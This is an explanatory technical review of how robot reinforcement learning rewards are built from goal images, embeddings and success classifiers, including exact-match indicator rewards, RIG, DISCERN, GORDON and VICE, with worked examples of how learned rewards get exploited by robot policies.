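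They also turned a learned graded score into a strict test. The agent received a single reward of 1 once the score for an instruction passed a high threshold, and nothing before that. One agent's result in a grid world rose from 12.4 to 31.2. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge* it barely changed, from 0.142 to 0.137, because the strict test did not make rewards more frequent. Combined with an exploration bonus, a version that also reduced the reward for instructions it had rewarded too often reached 0.267, compared with 0.174 for the bonus alone. In that game, the strict signal was most useful when something else helped the agent find successes.

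### Paying only for an exact match

For Lin and colleagues, relabelling provides the successes, so the test itself can be as strict as possible. Their *indicator reward* compares the observation after an action, o′, with the goal observation g:

r(o′, g) = 1 if o′ = g, and −1 otherwise

A reward given only when the observation exactly matches the goal has no false positives, as long as identical observations always come from identical states. A box hidden behind the forearm breaks that assumption. The reward also has a huge number of false negatives, so almost all its positive rewards come from relabelling, which sets an action's goal to the observation that followed it.

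Such labels are too crude to train a comparator, but they are enough to train a Q-function, because the Bellman equation carries each reward back to the actions that led to it. If the policy needs n unsuccessful steps before it reaches the goal and then stays there, the value is

Q = (2γⁿ − 1) / (1 − γ)

Lin and colleagues used a discount factor γ of 0.98 for rollouts of 50 steps. With this factor, the value is 50 when the next observation is the goal, 48 when the goal is one step further away, and about 31.7 when it is ten steps further. Because the value falls steadily with distance, the action with the highest value is the one on the quickest route to the goal image.

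Two additions make this work in practice. The first, *reward balancing*, controls which goals the algorithm attaches to a recorded action:

- With probability 0.45, the goal is the very next observation, and the reward is 1.
- With probability 0.45, the goal is an observation from at least two steps later in the same rollout. The reward is almost certainly −1, and the record helps the Q-function learn about goals that take several steps to reach.
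- With probability 0.1, the goal is the original one. The reward is again almost certainly −1, and these records keep the training goals closer to those the robot will receive.

The unbalanced version relabels 90% of records with a later observation chosen at random. In a 50-step rollout, that observation is rarely the next one, so only about 8% of the rewards are positive.

The second addition is *reward filtering*, which removes probable false negatives. Suppose the gripper barely moves between two observations and the box is in place in both. The images differ slightly, so the indicator reward is −1 even though a person would call this a success. The algorithm checks the label against the Q-function:

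1. If the action reaches the goal and the robot stays there, the value is 1/(1 − 0.98) = 50.
2. If the action does not reach the goal, the robot must receive at least one reward of −1 first, so the value can be at most −1 + 0.98 × 50 = 48.
3. The threshold is the midpoint, 49. When the reward is −1 but the Q-function gives a value above 49, the algorithm discards the record.

The filter would therefore remove the record if its value were 49.6 and keep it if the value were 47. The filter depends on the Q-function already being accurate. If the network overestimates a value, the filter can discard the records that would correct it. Lin and colleagues start the network with low values to prevent this early in training.

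Whether balancing or filtering mattered more depended on the task. The two simulated reaching tasks, with 50 steps per rollout, needed balancing for the best results. A rope-pushing task with three steps could not be learned without filtering. Rollout length may explain the difference. With three steps, a randomly chosen later observation is often the next one, so more than half of the rewards are positive even without balancing. Filtering is also easier with three steps. Lin and colleagues set γ to 2/3 for that task, which makes the two values 3 and 1 on a scale from −3 to 3. With 50 steps, the values are 50 and 48 on a scale from −50 to 50, so a much smaller relative error can put an estimate on the wrong side of the threshold.

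### What exactness costs

A policy that aims for one exact image may take longer than a policy that can stop as soon as the box is close enough. Lin and colleagues derive a limit on the delay. Let D(a, b) be the smallest number of steps from observation a to observation b, and let G be the set of all observations that count as success, including the goal image g. Then define

- t₁ as the number of steps from the present observation to the nearest member of G,
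- t₂ as the number of steps from the present observation to g itself, and
- d as the largest number of steps needed to get from any member of G to any other.

One way to reach g is to go through some other successful observation o. The shortest route to g cannot be longer than this detour:

t₂ ≤ D(present, o) + D(o, g)

If o is the nearest member of G, the first term is t₁. The second is at most d, because o and g both belong to G. Therefore

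t₂ ≤ t₁ + d

The policy enters G no later than it reaches g, so it achieves true success within t₁ + d steps. If the nearest success is 12 steps away and d is 3, the policy needs at most 15 steps, which is 25% more than the minimum. If the nearest success is 2 steps away, with the same d, it may need 5 steps, which is 150% more.

The bound applies to a policy that has learned the quickest route to g. It doesn't limit training time. It is useful only when d is small. If success means that the box is in place with the arm in any position, d includes the time to move the arm into its photographed pose. If the lamp in the photograph has since burnt out, no action can reproduce the image, so d is infinite.

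The exactness of an indicator reward can also make a policy more precise. In a simulated reaching task with a tolerance of 5 cm, the policy trained on the true reward stopped improving once it was within 5 cm of the target, while the policy trained on the indicator reward kept getting closer. With the indicator reward, the user didn't have to choose a tolerance either.

### Pushing a rope

In the hardest test, a robot arm had to push a simulated rope of 15 links into the shape shown in a goal image. Each action was one push, defined by where the gripper started and stopped. Lin and colleagues made each goal by pushing the rope twice, with those pushes hidden from the policy, and allowed the robot three pushes to reproduce the resulting shape. The policy received only images with depth measurements.

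One experiment compared the indicator reward with the true reward and with three graded rewards. Each graded reward was higher when the current image and the goal image had more similar *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to images. The robot learned to shape the rope reasonably accurately only with the true reward or with the indicator reward plus balancing and filtering. With the graded rewards, it learned to make rope shapes that earned high rewards but didn't match the goal.

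These results are good evidence that a policy can exploit embedding rewards, but they don't show that graded rewards are worse in general. The three graded rewards were also learned, whereas the indicator reward was not, so it had no learned errors to exploit. Each result also comes from only two training runs.

Lin and colleagues also compared the indicator reward with the true reward on a physical arm, which had to reach the position shown in an image. The two performed about equally well. Without balancing and filtering, the indicator reward did much worse, and training eventually diverged. The physical arm did not have to move any objects, so the rope result has been shown only in simulation.

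### Graded rewards from exact distances

Graded rewards can fail even when they use perfect measurements. Andrychowicz and colleagues replaced HER's strict reward with several rewards based on the exact distance between the object and its target. Some penalised the remaining distance, and others rewarded the robot for reducing it. The robot didn't learn pushing, sliding or pick-and-place with any of them, with or without HER. Rescaling the rewards, limiting large distances and adding a reward for moving the gripper towards the object didn't help either.

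Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest two reasons why training a robot arm with a distance reward can fail. The reward accumulates throughout the rollout, but success depends only on where the object is at the end. The reward also penalises moving the object the wrong way, which an untrained arm can hardly avoid. In some of their experiments, the arm learned not to touch the object at all.

The best of their distance rewards, the negative squared distance, shows how this can happen. Suppose the box is 40 cm from its target. If the arm leaves it alone, the reward at each step is −40² = −1,600. If a clumsy push is equally likely to move the box 10 cm closer or 10 cm farther away, the next reward is −900 or −2,500, an average of −1,700. Until the arm can control its pushes, leaving the box alone gives a higher reward on average.

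Graded rewards did better in a later study by some of the same researchers. *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018) tested strict and distance-based rewards on similar arm tasks and on a simulated robotic hand. Hindsight experience replay (HER) worked best with strict rewards but could also learn from graded ones. Without HER, graded rewards were usually easier to learn from. HER's relabelling therefore seems to remove the main disadvantage of a strict reward, which is that the robot rarely receives it.

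Plappert and colleagues add two explanations for the remaining difference. The Q-function only has to separate successful states from failed ones under a strict reward, but must approximate a complicated function of positions and rotations under a graded one. A graded reward also favours one way of doing the task. A hand may do better by getting a good grip on a block before turning it, but a reward based on the block's orientation encourages it to start turning at once.

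### Graded scores from a learned model

Lee and colleagues found the opposite ranking when a model had to learn the reward from videos. They used three simulated manipulation tasks and a policy already trained on demonstrations. For each task, the simulator's own measurements supplied labels for recorded rollouts, and a vision-language model learned to predict those labels from video. The labels took one of three forms:

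- *Binary success*: 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.
- *Continuous progress*: any number from 0 to 1.
- *Discrete progress*: a whole number from 1 to 5.

The policy received the model's prediction once, at the end of each rollout. It learned almost as well from either progress score, continuous or discrete, as from the simulator's true binary reward, but did significantly worse with the learned binary reward. The two progress scores gave similar results, and Lee and colleagues chose the discrete five-level scale for their later work because people can label it more consistently.

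The two findings are compatible because the experiments differed in almost every respect that matters here.

| | Andrychowicz and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policy at the start | Untrained | Trained on demonstrations |
| Graded reward | Exact distance from the simulator | Learned prediction from video |
| When the robot received it | After every action | At the end of the rollout |
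| Strict reward in the comparison | Exact | Learned prediction from video |
| Better signal | Strict | Graded |

A score at the end of a rollout doesn't penalise each wrong move, so the robot has less incentive to avoid the box. A policy trained on demonstrations should also already be able to handle the objects. Most importantly, Lee and colleagues' true binary reward worked well, and the weakness was in the learned version of it.

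Small mistakes by the reward model probably do more harm when its verdict is binary. Suppose one rollout puts the box in place and another leaves it just short, and the model confuses the two. On the five-level scale, the success gets 4 instead of 5 and the near miss gets 5 instead of 4, so each is off by a quarter of the scale. With a binary verdict, the success gets nothing and the near miss gets the full reward. A graded score also separates a failure in which the robot lifted the object from one in which it missed, so the policy can learn from both. The study had no policy trained on the simulator's true progress score, so it can't show how much of the graded score's advantage came from this extra information and how much from the milder errors.

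Progress scores can also be wrong. In *Dream2Reward*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out that a score can stay high after a wrong move because the scene still looks like a late stage of the task. For example, a box that has just slid past its target looks much like one about to reach it. Their reward model compares the robot's latest movement with the change it predicts for a successful attempt, which lowers the reward for overshooting, moving the wrong way or standing still.

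### Combining the two

A robot can also receive both a strict reward for finishing and a graded reward along the way. *DenseReward* (2026) describes this for a policy pretrained on a set of simulated tasks. A learned model scores progress after every five actions, with the scores scaled so that their total remains comparable to the simulator's reward for completing the task. Training with both rewards matched or beat training with the completion reward alone.

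The danger is that the policy will learn to collect the graded reward instead of finishing. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, construct a graded reward that avoids this under certain conditions. Their method sorts past rollouts into successes and failures, and compares how often each group contained a given state and action at a given step. The combined reward is

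r = r_success + λ · clip( log( w⁺ / w⁻ ) )

Here w⁺ and w⁻ are the frequencies among successes and failures, λ sets the weight of the graded part, and the clip keeps that part within fixed limits. If a certain grip occurs in 30% of successful rollouts and 10% of failed ones, the logarithm is log 3, or about 1.1; swapping the frequencies makes it about −1.1. Exact counts are impractical with camera images, so the ratio comes from a classifier trained to tell successes from failures.

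Tsao and colleagues prove that if every action has a fixed outcome, any policy that maximises the combined reward also maximises true success. The proof relies on a robot being able to repeat a past success from the same state and action. Physical robots don't strictly meet this condition, but the method still sped up training on real manipulation tasks. In simulation, it made fine-tuning a large pretrained policy about twice as fast.

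Both methods need a correct success signal, which a robot outside a simulator usually lacks. Liang and colleagues use Robometer, which gives a progress score at every step and a separate probability of success. The rollout ends as a success once that probability exceeds 0.6. A negative base reward offsets the progress score, so the robot can receive a positive reward only at the end of a successful rollout. Without such an offset, a robot that held the box just short of its place for 40 steps, with a progress score of 0.9, would collect 36 points. Subtracting 1 point per step would turn that into a loss of 4 points. The success prediction can still be wrong, and a false positive both rewards the robot and ends the rollout before it can finish the task.

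## Measuring closeness to a goal image in a learned representation

The simplest learned comparator passes two images through a neural network called an *encoder*, which turns each of them into an embedding. The reward is the negative distance between the embedding of the current image s and that of the goal image g:

r(s, g) = −‖e(s) − e(g)‖

The reward is 0 when the two embeddings are identical and becomes more negative as they move apart. An embedding contains far fewer numbers than an image has pixels, so the encoder discards most of the image, and the reward depends only on what it keeps. The reward is useful if the encoder keeps the red box's position and discards the lighting. If it keeps the arm's pose but discards the box, the robot can get a high reward by matching the arm's pose in the goal image, wherever the box is.

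### Reinforcement learning with imagined goals

Nair and colleagues built a full training system around this reward and called it reinforcement learning with imagined goals (RIG). Its encoder is half of a *variational autoencoder* (VAE), a pair of networks that learns to compress images and rebuild them. For each number in the embedding, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a variance σ². The decoder receives a random draw z from the resulting bell curves and predicts every pixel of the original image. Training reduces

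loss = reconstruction error + β · KL( q(z | s) ‖ p(z) )

Here q(z | s) is the encoder's distribution for image s, and p(z) is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from p. This term penalizes every detail the encoder records. It also packs the embeddings closely enough that a random draw from p usually corresponds to a plausible image. Nair and colleagues set the weight β to 5. Training requires no image labels, and afterward μ serves as the embedding.

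The whole procedure is as follows:

1. A random policy moves the arm, and the VAE trains on the resulting images. Nair and colleagues used 100 images for simulated reaching and 10,000 for their other simulated tasks.
2. The algorithm fits a bell curve to the embeddings of those images, because they never match p(z) exactly.
3. At the start of each rollout, it draws a random embedding from the fitted curve and gives it to the policy as a goal. These are the imagined goals, and they allow the robot to practise without a supply of photographs.
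4. The policy, which receives embeddings instead of images, pursues the goal, and the robot stores every step.
5. To train the Q-function, the algorithm relabels the stored steps. Half of the new goals are fresh draws from the fitted curve, and half are embeddings of images from later in the same rollout, as in HER's "future" strategy. It recomputes the reward for each new goal.
6. From time to time, the VAE trains again on a mixture of the original images and those that the policy has since collected.

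Afterwards, a user can supply a real photograph, and the policy pursues its embedding.

The mixture in step 5 may also help explain why Andrychowicz and colleagues couldn't train an arm on exact distances. When Nair and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same family of simulated tasks, HER alone again often failed with distance rewards, but it did reasonably well once half the substitute goals came from the whole range of possible goals. A distance is informative for any goal, including one the rollout never reached, so the substitute goals don't all have to be achieved outcomes.

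The reward also has an interpretation as a probability. Given image s, the encoder assigns the goal embedding z_g the log-probability

log q(z_g | s) = −½ Σ (z_g,i − μ_i)² / σ_i² − Σ log σ_i + constant

If the variances are the same for every image, raising this log-probability is equivalent to reducing the distance to z_g, with the difference in each dimension divided by its σ. This weighted distance performed significantly worse than the unweighted distance in simulated pushing. Nair and colleagues suspect that very small variances inflated the rewards. For example, when σ is 0.01, a difference of 0.1 becomes a distance of 10.

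### How well RIG worked

In simulation, RIG learned to reach and push from images alone and performed almost as well as a policy trained on exact positions. With two pucks to push, it did better than that policy, probably because the exact distance reward could leave the policy stuck in a poor solution. RIG clearly beat adapted versions of earlier methods, including HER with a pixel-distance reward and a system that measured distances in an ordinary autoencoder. A policy trained only with two pucks did just as well with one or none.

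On a physical arm, learning to reach took about 10,000 steps, or roughly an hour, and learning to push a puck took about 25,000. Over 15 test rollouts, the puck ended an average of 4.5 cm from its target with RIG and 14.9 cm with HER using pixel distance. Nair and colleagues measured these distances by hand. They had no record of the puck's position during training, so their learning curve for real pushing shows only the learned reward, which would also have risen if the policy had been exploiting it.

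They then changed one component at a time in the simulated tasks. In pushing, learning was faster with the embedding distance than with the pixel distance. Relabelling with only "future" goals or only imagined ones was much better than no relabelling, and an even mixture of the two was best by a large margin. The initial set of random images was unnecessary, since a VAE that started untrained and was updated every 3,000 steps on images the robot had collected also led to a good policy, though on a slightly easier version of the pushing task.

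The tests measured how far both the arm and the puck were from their positions in the goal image. RIG therefore had to match the arm's position too, which doesn't matter to a user who only wants the object moved.

### Other ways to decide which images are close

A VAE places two images close together when the decoder can rebuild them from similar numbers. Warde-Farley, Van de Wiele and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Control through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards*, used a guessing game instead. Their method, DISCERN, gives the policy a goal image g from a store of past observations. When the rollout ends, a comparator sees the final image s_T and has to pick g out of a line-up that also contains K decoys from the same store. The probability it gives to the right answer is

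exp(b · cos(s_T, g)) / [ exp(b · cos(s_T, g)) + Σ exp(b · cos(s_T, d_k)) ]

where cos is the cosine similarity of two embeddings (1 if they point in the same direction), d_k is a decoy, and b is K + 1. Suppose there are three decoys, and the final image has a similarity of 0.9 to the goal and 0.3 to each decoy. The probability is then 36.6 / (36.6 + 3 × 3.3), or 0.79. Training the comparator raises this number. The policy's reward is the similarity itself, 0.9 here, and arrives only at the last step.

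This training places a final image near the goal the policy was pursuing and far from the other goals. The embedding can omit anything the policy cannot influence, because it does not help identify which goal the policy was pursuing. In the video game *Seaquest*, the policy learned to move its submarine to the position in the goal image and disregarded the fish. It reached a large fraction of its goals there and in *Montezuma's Revenge*, whereas rewards based on pixels, an autoencoder or an adversarial classifier did not lead to reliable success in either game.

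The drawback for a robot is that an untrained arm can't influence the box either. At that stage the box's final position doesn't depend on the policy's goal, but the arm's pose depends strongly on it, so the comparator can identify the goal from the arm alone. The results are consistent with this. When DISCERN had to balance a pole on a cart, it learned to match the cart's position but not the pole's angle. On a simulated arm that had to handle objects, neither DISCERN nor any of the methods it was compared with reached more than a negligible share of the goals.

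Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues (2017), in *Time-Contrastive Networks*, obtained their training signal from two cameras filming the same scene. They trained the encoder on triplets of frames so that

‖e(anchor) − e(positive)‖² + margin < ‖e(anchor) − e(negative)‖²

The anchor and the positive show the same moment from different viewpoints. The negative shows a different moment in the same recording, often one that looks almost identical. The encoder has to discard camera angle, lighting and blur to bring the two viewpoints together, while keeping small changes, such as the tilt of a cup, that separate neighbouring moments. DISCERN treats time in nearly the opposite way. Its relabelling gives full reward to frames from just before the end of a rollout, which draws neighbouring frames together.

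Sermanet and colleagues trained this encoder on about an hour of footage of people and robots handling cups. They then rewarded a physical arm at each step for matching the corresponding frame of a single video of a person pouring. The arm learned to pour beads consistently after 10 rounds of 10 rollouts. It failed with every other embedding they tried, including one trained on the same footage without pairing the cameras.

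Sermanet and colleagues tested each embedding by using it to match frames of one pouring video to frames at the same stage of another. Features from a network trained to classify photographs had an error of 29.8%, slightly worse than picking frames at random (28.1%), while the two-camera encoder had an error of 18.8%. Classification training teaches a network to give a cup the same label whether it is full or empty, which does little to make the features record how full it is.

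Even the two-camera encoder was much less accurate on some attributes than on others. It misjudged whether the hand was touching the container 7.8% of the time, but it misjudged whether the receiving cup held any liquid, the true measure of success, 31.5% of the time. Guessing would be wrong about the liquid about 48% of the time. The robot probably still learned to pour because it copied the whole motion, and a motion that closely follows a successful pour usually moves the beads too.

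### When posing the arm pays better than moving the box

A VAE sums its reconstruction error over pixels, so a large arm outweighs a small box, just as it does in a pixel-by-pixel comparison. The encoder therefore reduces its loss most by encoding the arm accurately, and it may leave the box out. For example, if omitting the box's position raises the reconstruction error by 15 and including it raises the KL term by 4, then with a KL weight β of 5, including it adds 20 to the loss and removes only 15. Two images that differ only in the box's position then have the same embedding, and the robot can receive the maximum reward with the box in the wrong place.

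More often, the embedding encodes the box but gives it little weight. For example, an embedding might have two numbers, one for the arm and one for the box, with the goal at (0, 0).

| Situation | Arm number | Box number | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 2 | −8.25 |
| Only the box is in place | 8 | 0 | −8.00 |
| Only the arm is in place | 0 | 2 | −2.00 |
| Both are in place | 0 | 0 | 0 |

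Posing the arm gives 76% of the available improvement, and moving the box gives 3%. Once the arm is posed, it has to leave that pose to push the box. If the push takes six steps, with the arm number at 3 and the box number still at 2, each step has a reward of −3.61 and the total is −21.6. Leaving the box alone for ten steps totals −20. So with ten steps left, the policy with the highest return never touches the box, and an arm that often fumbles its pushes would need far more time before pushing became worthwhile.

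Pixel distance has a similar problem. According to *Vision-Language Model Predictive Control for Manipulation Planning and Trajectory Generation* (2025), a robot that should carry an object from A to B usually heads straight for B instead, because that brings its image closer to the goal image. Exploitation doesn't depend on the arm, though. In Lin and colleagues' rope experiment, policies found wrong rope shapes whose embeddings were close to the goal's.

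### Changed lighting, unfamiliar images and walls

Switching on a lamp or nudging the camera changes nearly every pixel, and an encoder has not been trained to ignore such changes if they never occurred in its training images. In *GORDON*, Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of changing the scene's colours in a simulated task where an arm puts shoes into a box. They divided the average total reward of successful rollouts by that of failed ones. All the distance rewards are negative, so a ratio below 1 means that successes score better, and a ratio above 1 means that failures do. For XIRL, an earlier reward based on image embeddings, the ratio rose from 0.898 to 1.759 after the colour change.

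The reward can fail even if the room doesn't change. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that as the policy improves, it may reach images the VAE never trained on, where the embeddings are arbitrary. Some of those embeddings may happen to lie near the goal, and the policy can exploit them. Retraining on newly collected images, as RIG does, makes this less likely. But those images aren't labeled with whether the robot succeeded, so the VAE learns to reconstruct them without learning whether the box matters more than the arm.

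Even when an embedding records every position correctly, distance to the goal can mislead because the straight path may be blocked. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Learn Goal-Conditioned Policy with Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, plotted the rewards of RIG and DISCERN in a maze with a wall across the middle. Both guided the agent poorly and could leave it stuck close to the goal but on the wrong side of the wall. Similarly, the survey by Liang and colleagues points out that when a robot arm has to back away for a better grip, a representation distance can score the move as a loss of progress. Embeddings trained to reflect the time needed to reach a goal, such as VIP, address this problem more directly.

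### Taking the robot out of the picture

If the arm dominates the comparison, one remedy is to score it separately. *Know Thyself* (2021) splits the cost of a planned movement into a robot part, such as the distance between gripper positions, and a world part, computed from the remaining pixels. The user can then lower the weight of the robot part. *ROLL* (2020) instead isolates the objects in each image and trains a VAE on them alone, adding a memory network to cope with objects that the arm temporarily hides. It learned faster and reached better final performance than the methods it was compared with.

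An object mask, which marks the pixels that belong to the object, can even supply the reward without an embedding. Shahriar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, mount the camera on the robot and reward it as the target fills more of the view:

r = 2 / (1 + exp(−10f)) − 1

where f is the fraction of the image that the mask covers. The reward is 0.24 at 5% and 0.76 at 20%. This works for approaching an object but can't tell whether a box is in its place. Masks can also track changes other than movement. In *Mash, Spread, Slice! Learning to Manipulate Object States via Visual Spatial Progress* (2025), a vision system marks which parts of an object the robot has already transformed, and these masks provide the reward for training on a physical robot.

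Protopapa and colleagues replace the image with a graph that lists each object's type, position and size, and the distances between objects. A network turns the graph into an embedding, giving double weight to objects that have moved and none to the robot. The reward is the negative distance to the average embedding of the final frames of the demonstrations. The table shows the ratio of rewards for successful attempts to rewards for failed ones in the shoe task, where lower is better. GraphIRL is an earlier method that also works from object positions.

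| Reward | Original scene | Changed colours | Noisy object positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| XIRL (images) | 0.898 | 1.759 | not tested |
| GraphIRL, with robot | 0.794 | 0.794 | 0.785 |
| GraphIRL, without robot | 0.877 | 0.877 | 0.876 |
| GORDON, with robot | 0.760 | 0.760 | 0.985 |
| GORDON, without robot | 0.629 | 0.629 | 0.583 |

Colour has no effect on the graph methods because their input contains no colours. Removing the robot helped GORDON but made GraphIRL worse, perhaps because the gripper's position indicates whether it is holding a shoe. The object positions came from the simulator, with about 1 cm of noise added. A real detector can also miss an object or confuse two of them, which this test does not cover.

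### Frozen features and a trained head

Large vision networks have improved since 2017, and researchers now rarely use a raw distance between their features. In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) start from DINOv3, a pretrained network that divides an image into a grid of patches and gives each patch its own embedding. They keep the whole grid, so the location of a small object isn't lost in a summary of the scene. Their model takes two camera views and a written goal, and outputs a score. They train only the *head*, a small network on top of DINOv3, on pairs of situations from 24 simulated tasks, using the simulator's reward to label the better situation in each pair.

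On new rollouts of those tasks, the head ranked more than 80% of pairs correctly when their true rewards differed by 6% to 70% of the full range. Accuracy fell for larger differences, partly because an object slipping out of the gripper changes the reward a lot but barely changes the image. After training on opening a drawer, accuracy on closing one was 51%, about the same as guessing. Krack and colleagues attribute this to the closing task's true reward, which is nearly all-or-nothing. Within expert rollouts, the head's ranking agreed much better with the true ranking.

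Krack and colleagues also trained policies on eight of the tasks, with the score φ added to the simulator's success signal. The extra reward at each step was γφ(s′) − φ(s), so the robot gained reward when the score rose and lost it when the score fell. Policies learned most of the tasks with this addition but not from the success signal alone. No policy learned one task, assembly, with any of the rewards, including the simulator's own graded one. The experiment doesn't show what a policy would do with the score as its only reward. The only evidence from a physical robot is example scores for expert rollouts, with no true reward to check them against.

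By 2026, researchers used the plain distance between two image embeddings mainly as a starting point. Liang and colleagues' survey treats distance to a goal or a demonstration as one of several ways to score progress, and many of its examples add a trained head, object masks or examples of failure. These additions supply task information that training on reconstruction or prediction tasks leaves out, but someone has to provide it. Krack and colleagues needed a simulator's reward function, and Protopapa and colleagues needed 25 demonstrations for each of their 3D tasks.

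Even with the robot removed, GORDON's distance was too imprecise near the end of a task. Separate policies for each stage of the shoe task, trained with this distance as the only reward, opened the box in 86.4% of trials but placed the first shoe in only 2.5% and the second in none. Many arrangements, such as a shoe resting on the edge of the box, are close to the goal in the embedding but don't satisfy it. Protopapa and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier on the same embeddings to recognise the last 3% of each demonstration, and added a bonus to the reward whenever the classifier's confidence was high enough. Success rose to 98.8% for opening the box, 98.8% for the first shoe and 95.0% for the second. Run in sequence, the three policies completed the whole task in 81.5% of trials.

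## Training a classifier to recognise success

GORDON's classifier only added a bonus to a distance reward, but a classifier can also supply the whole reward. The user collects images of the finished task and images of failures, and a neural network learns to output p(s), the probability that image s shows a success. Singh and colleagues use the logarithm of this probability as the reward:

r(s) = log p(s)

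The reward is the natural logarithm of p, the classifier's estimate of the probability of success. It is 0 when the classifier is certain of success, −0.7 when p is 0.5, −4.6 when p is 0.01 and −9.2 when p is 0.0001. Because the logarithm spreads out very small probabilities, the reward can rise as a box nears its target, long before p gets close to 1. Many later systems instead give a reward of 1 if p is above a threshold and 0 otherwise.

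A set of success images can describe goals that a single photograph cannot. Singh and colleagues trained an arm to put a book on a shelf with several empty slots, using images of the book in different slots. The policy usually chose the nearest slot, whereas a policy trained with one goal photograph would have aimed for the same slot every time. Similarly, if the images show the box on its mark with the arm in many positions, the classifier is unlikely to learn to favour any one pose.

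### Why a fixed classifier is easy to exploit

The simplest approach is to train the classifier once and leave it unchanged while the policy learns. Suppose its only input is the position x of the red box. The success images all show the box at 40 cm, and the failures come from a random policy that never moved it beyond 10 cm. This classifier fits the data:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.4 · (x − 25)))

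| Position of the box | p | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm (start) | 0.00005 | −10.0 |
| 10 cm | 0.002 | −6.0 |
| 28 cm | 0.77 | −0.26 |
| 40 cm (target) | 0.998 | −0.002 |
| 60 cm | above 0.999999 | almost exactly 0 |

The classifier labels every training image correctly, and would also do so for new images from the same two sources. But a policy that stops 12 cm short gets 97% of the available improvement, and one that pushes the box 20 cm too far scores slightly better than one that stops at the target. No failure image showed the box at 28 or 60 cm, so the training data didn't constrain the output there. A camera image has thousands of inputs instead of one, so many more such errors are possible, and training moves the policy towards those that score well.

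Singh and colleagues conclude that a fixed classifier is safe only if its failure images cover the entire state space. This is hard to achieve because the user would have to foresee the mistakes of a policy that has not been trained yet.

An accurate classifier can still give a poor reward if slower attempts accumulate higher scores. Mouliets, Ferrané and Cuayáhuitl (2021), in *Reward-Based Environment States for Robot Manipulation Policy Learning*, trained classifiers on 6,400 labelled images of a simulated humanoid picking up a cube. Average test accuracy was 98%, and the reward at each step was the predicted probability. A policy that received camera images averaged a reward of 2.5 and succeeded in 80% of attempts. Another, which received the last 15 rewards instead of an image, averaged only 1.8 but succeeded in 97%. Attempts that finished sooner earned less, presumably because they collected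 fewer positive scores. Using the log-probability avoids this particular problem because it is never above 0, so taking longer cannot add to the total.

### Using the policy's own states as failures

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, replaced the fixed set of failures with one that follows the policy. Their method, VICE, needs only examples of success from the user:

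1. The robot runs its current policy and records the states it visits.
2. The classifier trains to tell the user's success examples from those states, all of which it treats as failures.
3. The policy trains on the updated classifier's reward, and the loop starts again.

If the policy begins leaving the box at 28 cm or 60 cm, the next round of training includes many failures at that distance, and p falls there. The user doesn't have to guess where the policy will go wrong, because its own attempts supply the missing examples of failure.

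*SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces artificial images, a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones, and each improves in response to the other. In VICE, the policy corresponds to the generator and the classifier to the discriminator. If the generator succeeds, its images are indistinguishable from real ones and the discriminator can do no better than chance. This is the desired result in image generation, but it is a problem in VICE because the discriminator's output is also the reward.

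### Why real successes lose reward too

VICE labels everything the policy does as a failure, including its successes. The effect can be calculated. Let S(s) be how often state s occurs among the success examples and P(s) how often it occurs among the policy's states, with equal numbers of each in training. For each state, the classifier's output D(s) should minimise the usual classification loss:

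−S(s) · log D(s) − P(s) · log(1 − D(s))

The derivative with respect to D is zero when S/D = P/(1 − D), which gives

D(s) = S(s) / (S(s) + P(s))

The best possible classifier outputs 0 for a state that the policy visits but that never appears among the success examples. When the policy's states have the same distribution as the success examples, it outputs 0.5 for every state, including real successes.

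The decline begins well before that point. Suppose a fraction q of the policy's states are successes, distributed like the examples. For those states, P = qS, so D = 1/(1 + q).

| Share of the policy's states that are successes | Output for a real success | Log of the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| 25% | 0.80 | −0.22 |
| 50% | 0.67 | −0.41 |
| 100% | 0.50 | −0.69 |

The policy can still learn, because the classifier's output falls towards 0 for the failures the policy visits, and the logarithm of a number near 0 is far below −0.69. But the output is no longer the probability of success. With a threshold of 0.85, the ideal classifier would reject every real success once q passed about 18%.

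The reward also depends on how closely the policy's mixture of successes matches the mixture in the user's examples. Suppose half the examples show a book in the left slot and half in the right, but the policy's successes are all on the left. At q = 100%, the classifier's output is 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or one third, for the left slot and 1 for the right. The reward then pushes the policy towards the right slot, although the user doesn't care which one it uses. A third slot that appears in none of the examples would get an output of 0 as soon as the policy used it.

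Fu and colleagues build the policy's own action probabilities into the classifier, which separates the learned reward from the comparison with the policy:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s))

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. Rearranging gives

log D − log(1 − D) = f(s, a) − log π(a | s)

The policy maximises the right-hand side, where the function f is the learned reward and the second term is a bonus for varied behaviour. When D is one half, the two terms cancel for every action, so changing the policy would not increase their sum.

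### How VICE compared with a fixed classifier

The experiments used three simulated tasks: steering a point through a maze, walking a four-legged "ant" to a spot 3 m away, and pushing a cylinder with an arm. The maze and pushing policies received images. Fu and colleagues supplied 1,000 success states for the maze, 500 for the ant and 10,000 for pushing. The fixed classifier was trained on the same success states and an equal number of failures from a random policy. A third reward was 1 inside the true goal region and 0 elsewhere. The table gives the average final distance to the goal over five trials, so lower is better.

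| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | True binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Ant | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pushing | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

With the fixed classifier, the ant covered little of the required 3 m and the arm failed to push the cylinder to its goal. VICE beat the true reward on both tasks, though its lead is less certain for the ant, where results varied widely between trials. Fu and colleagues attribute the lead to VICE's score rising gradually on the way to the goal. In pushing, VICE did about as well as a hand-written reward based on the exact positions of the arm and cylinder.

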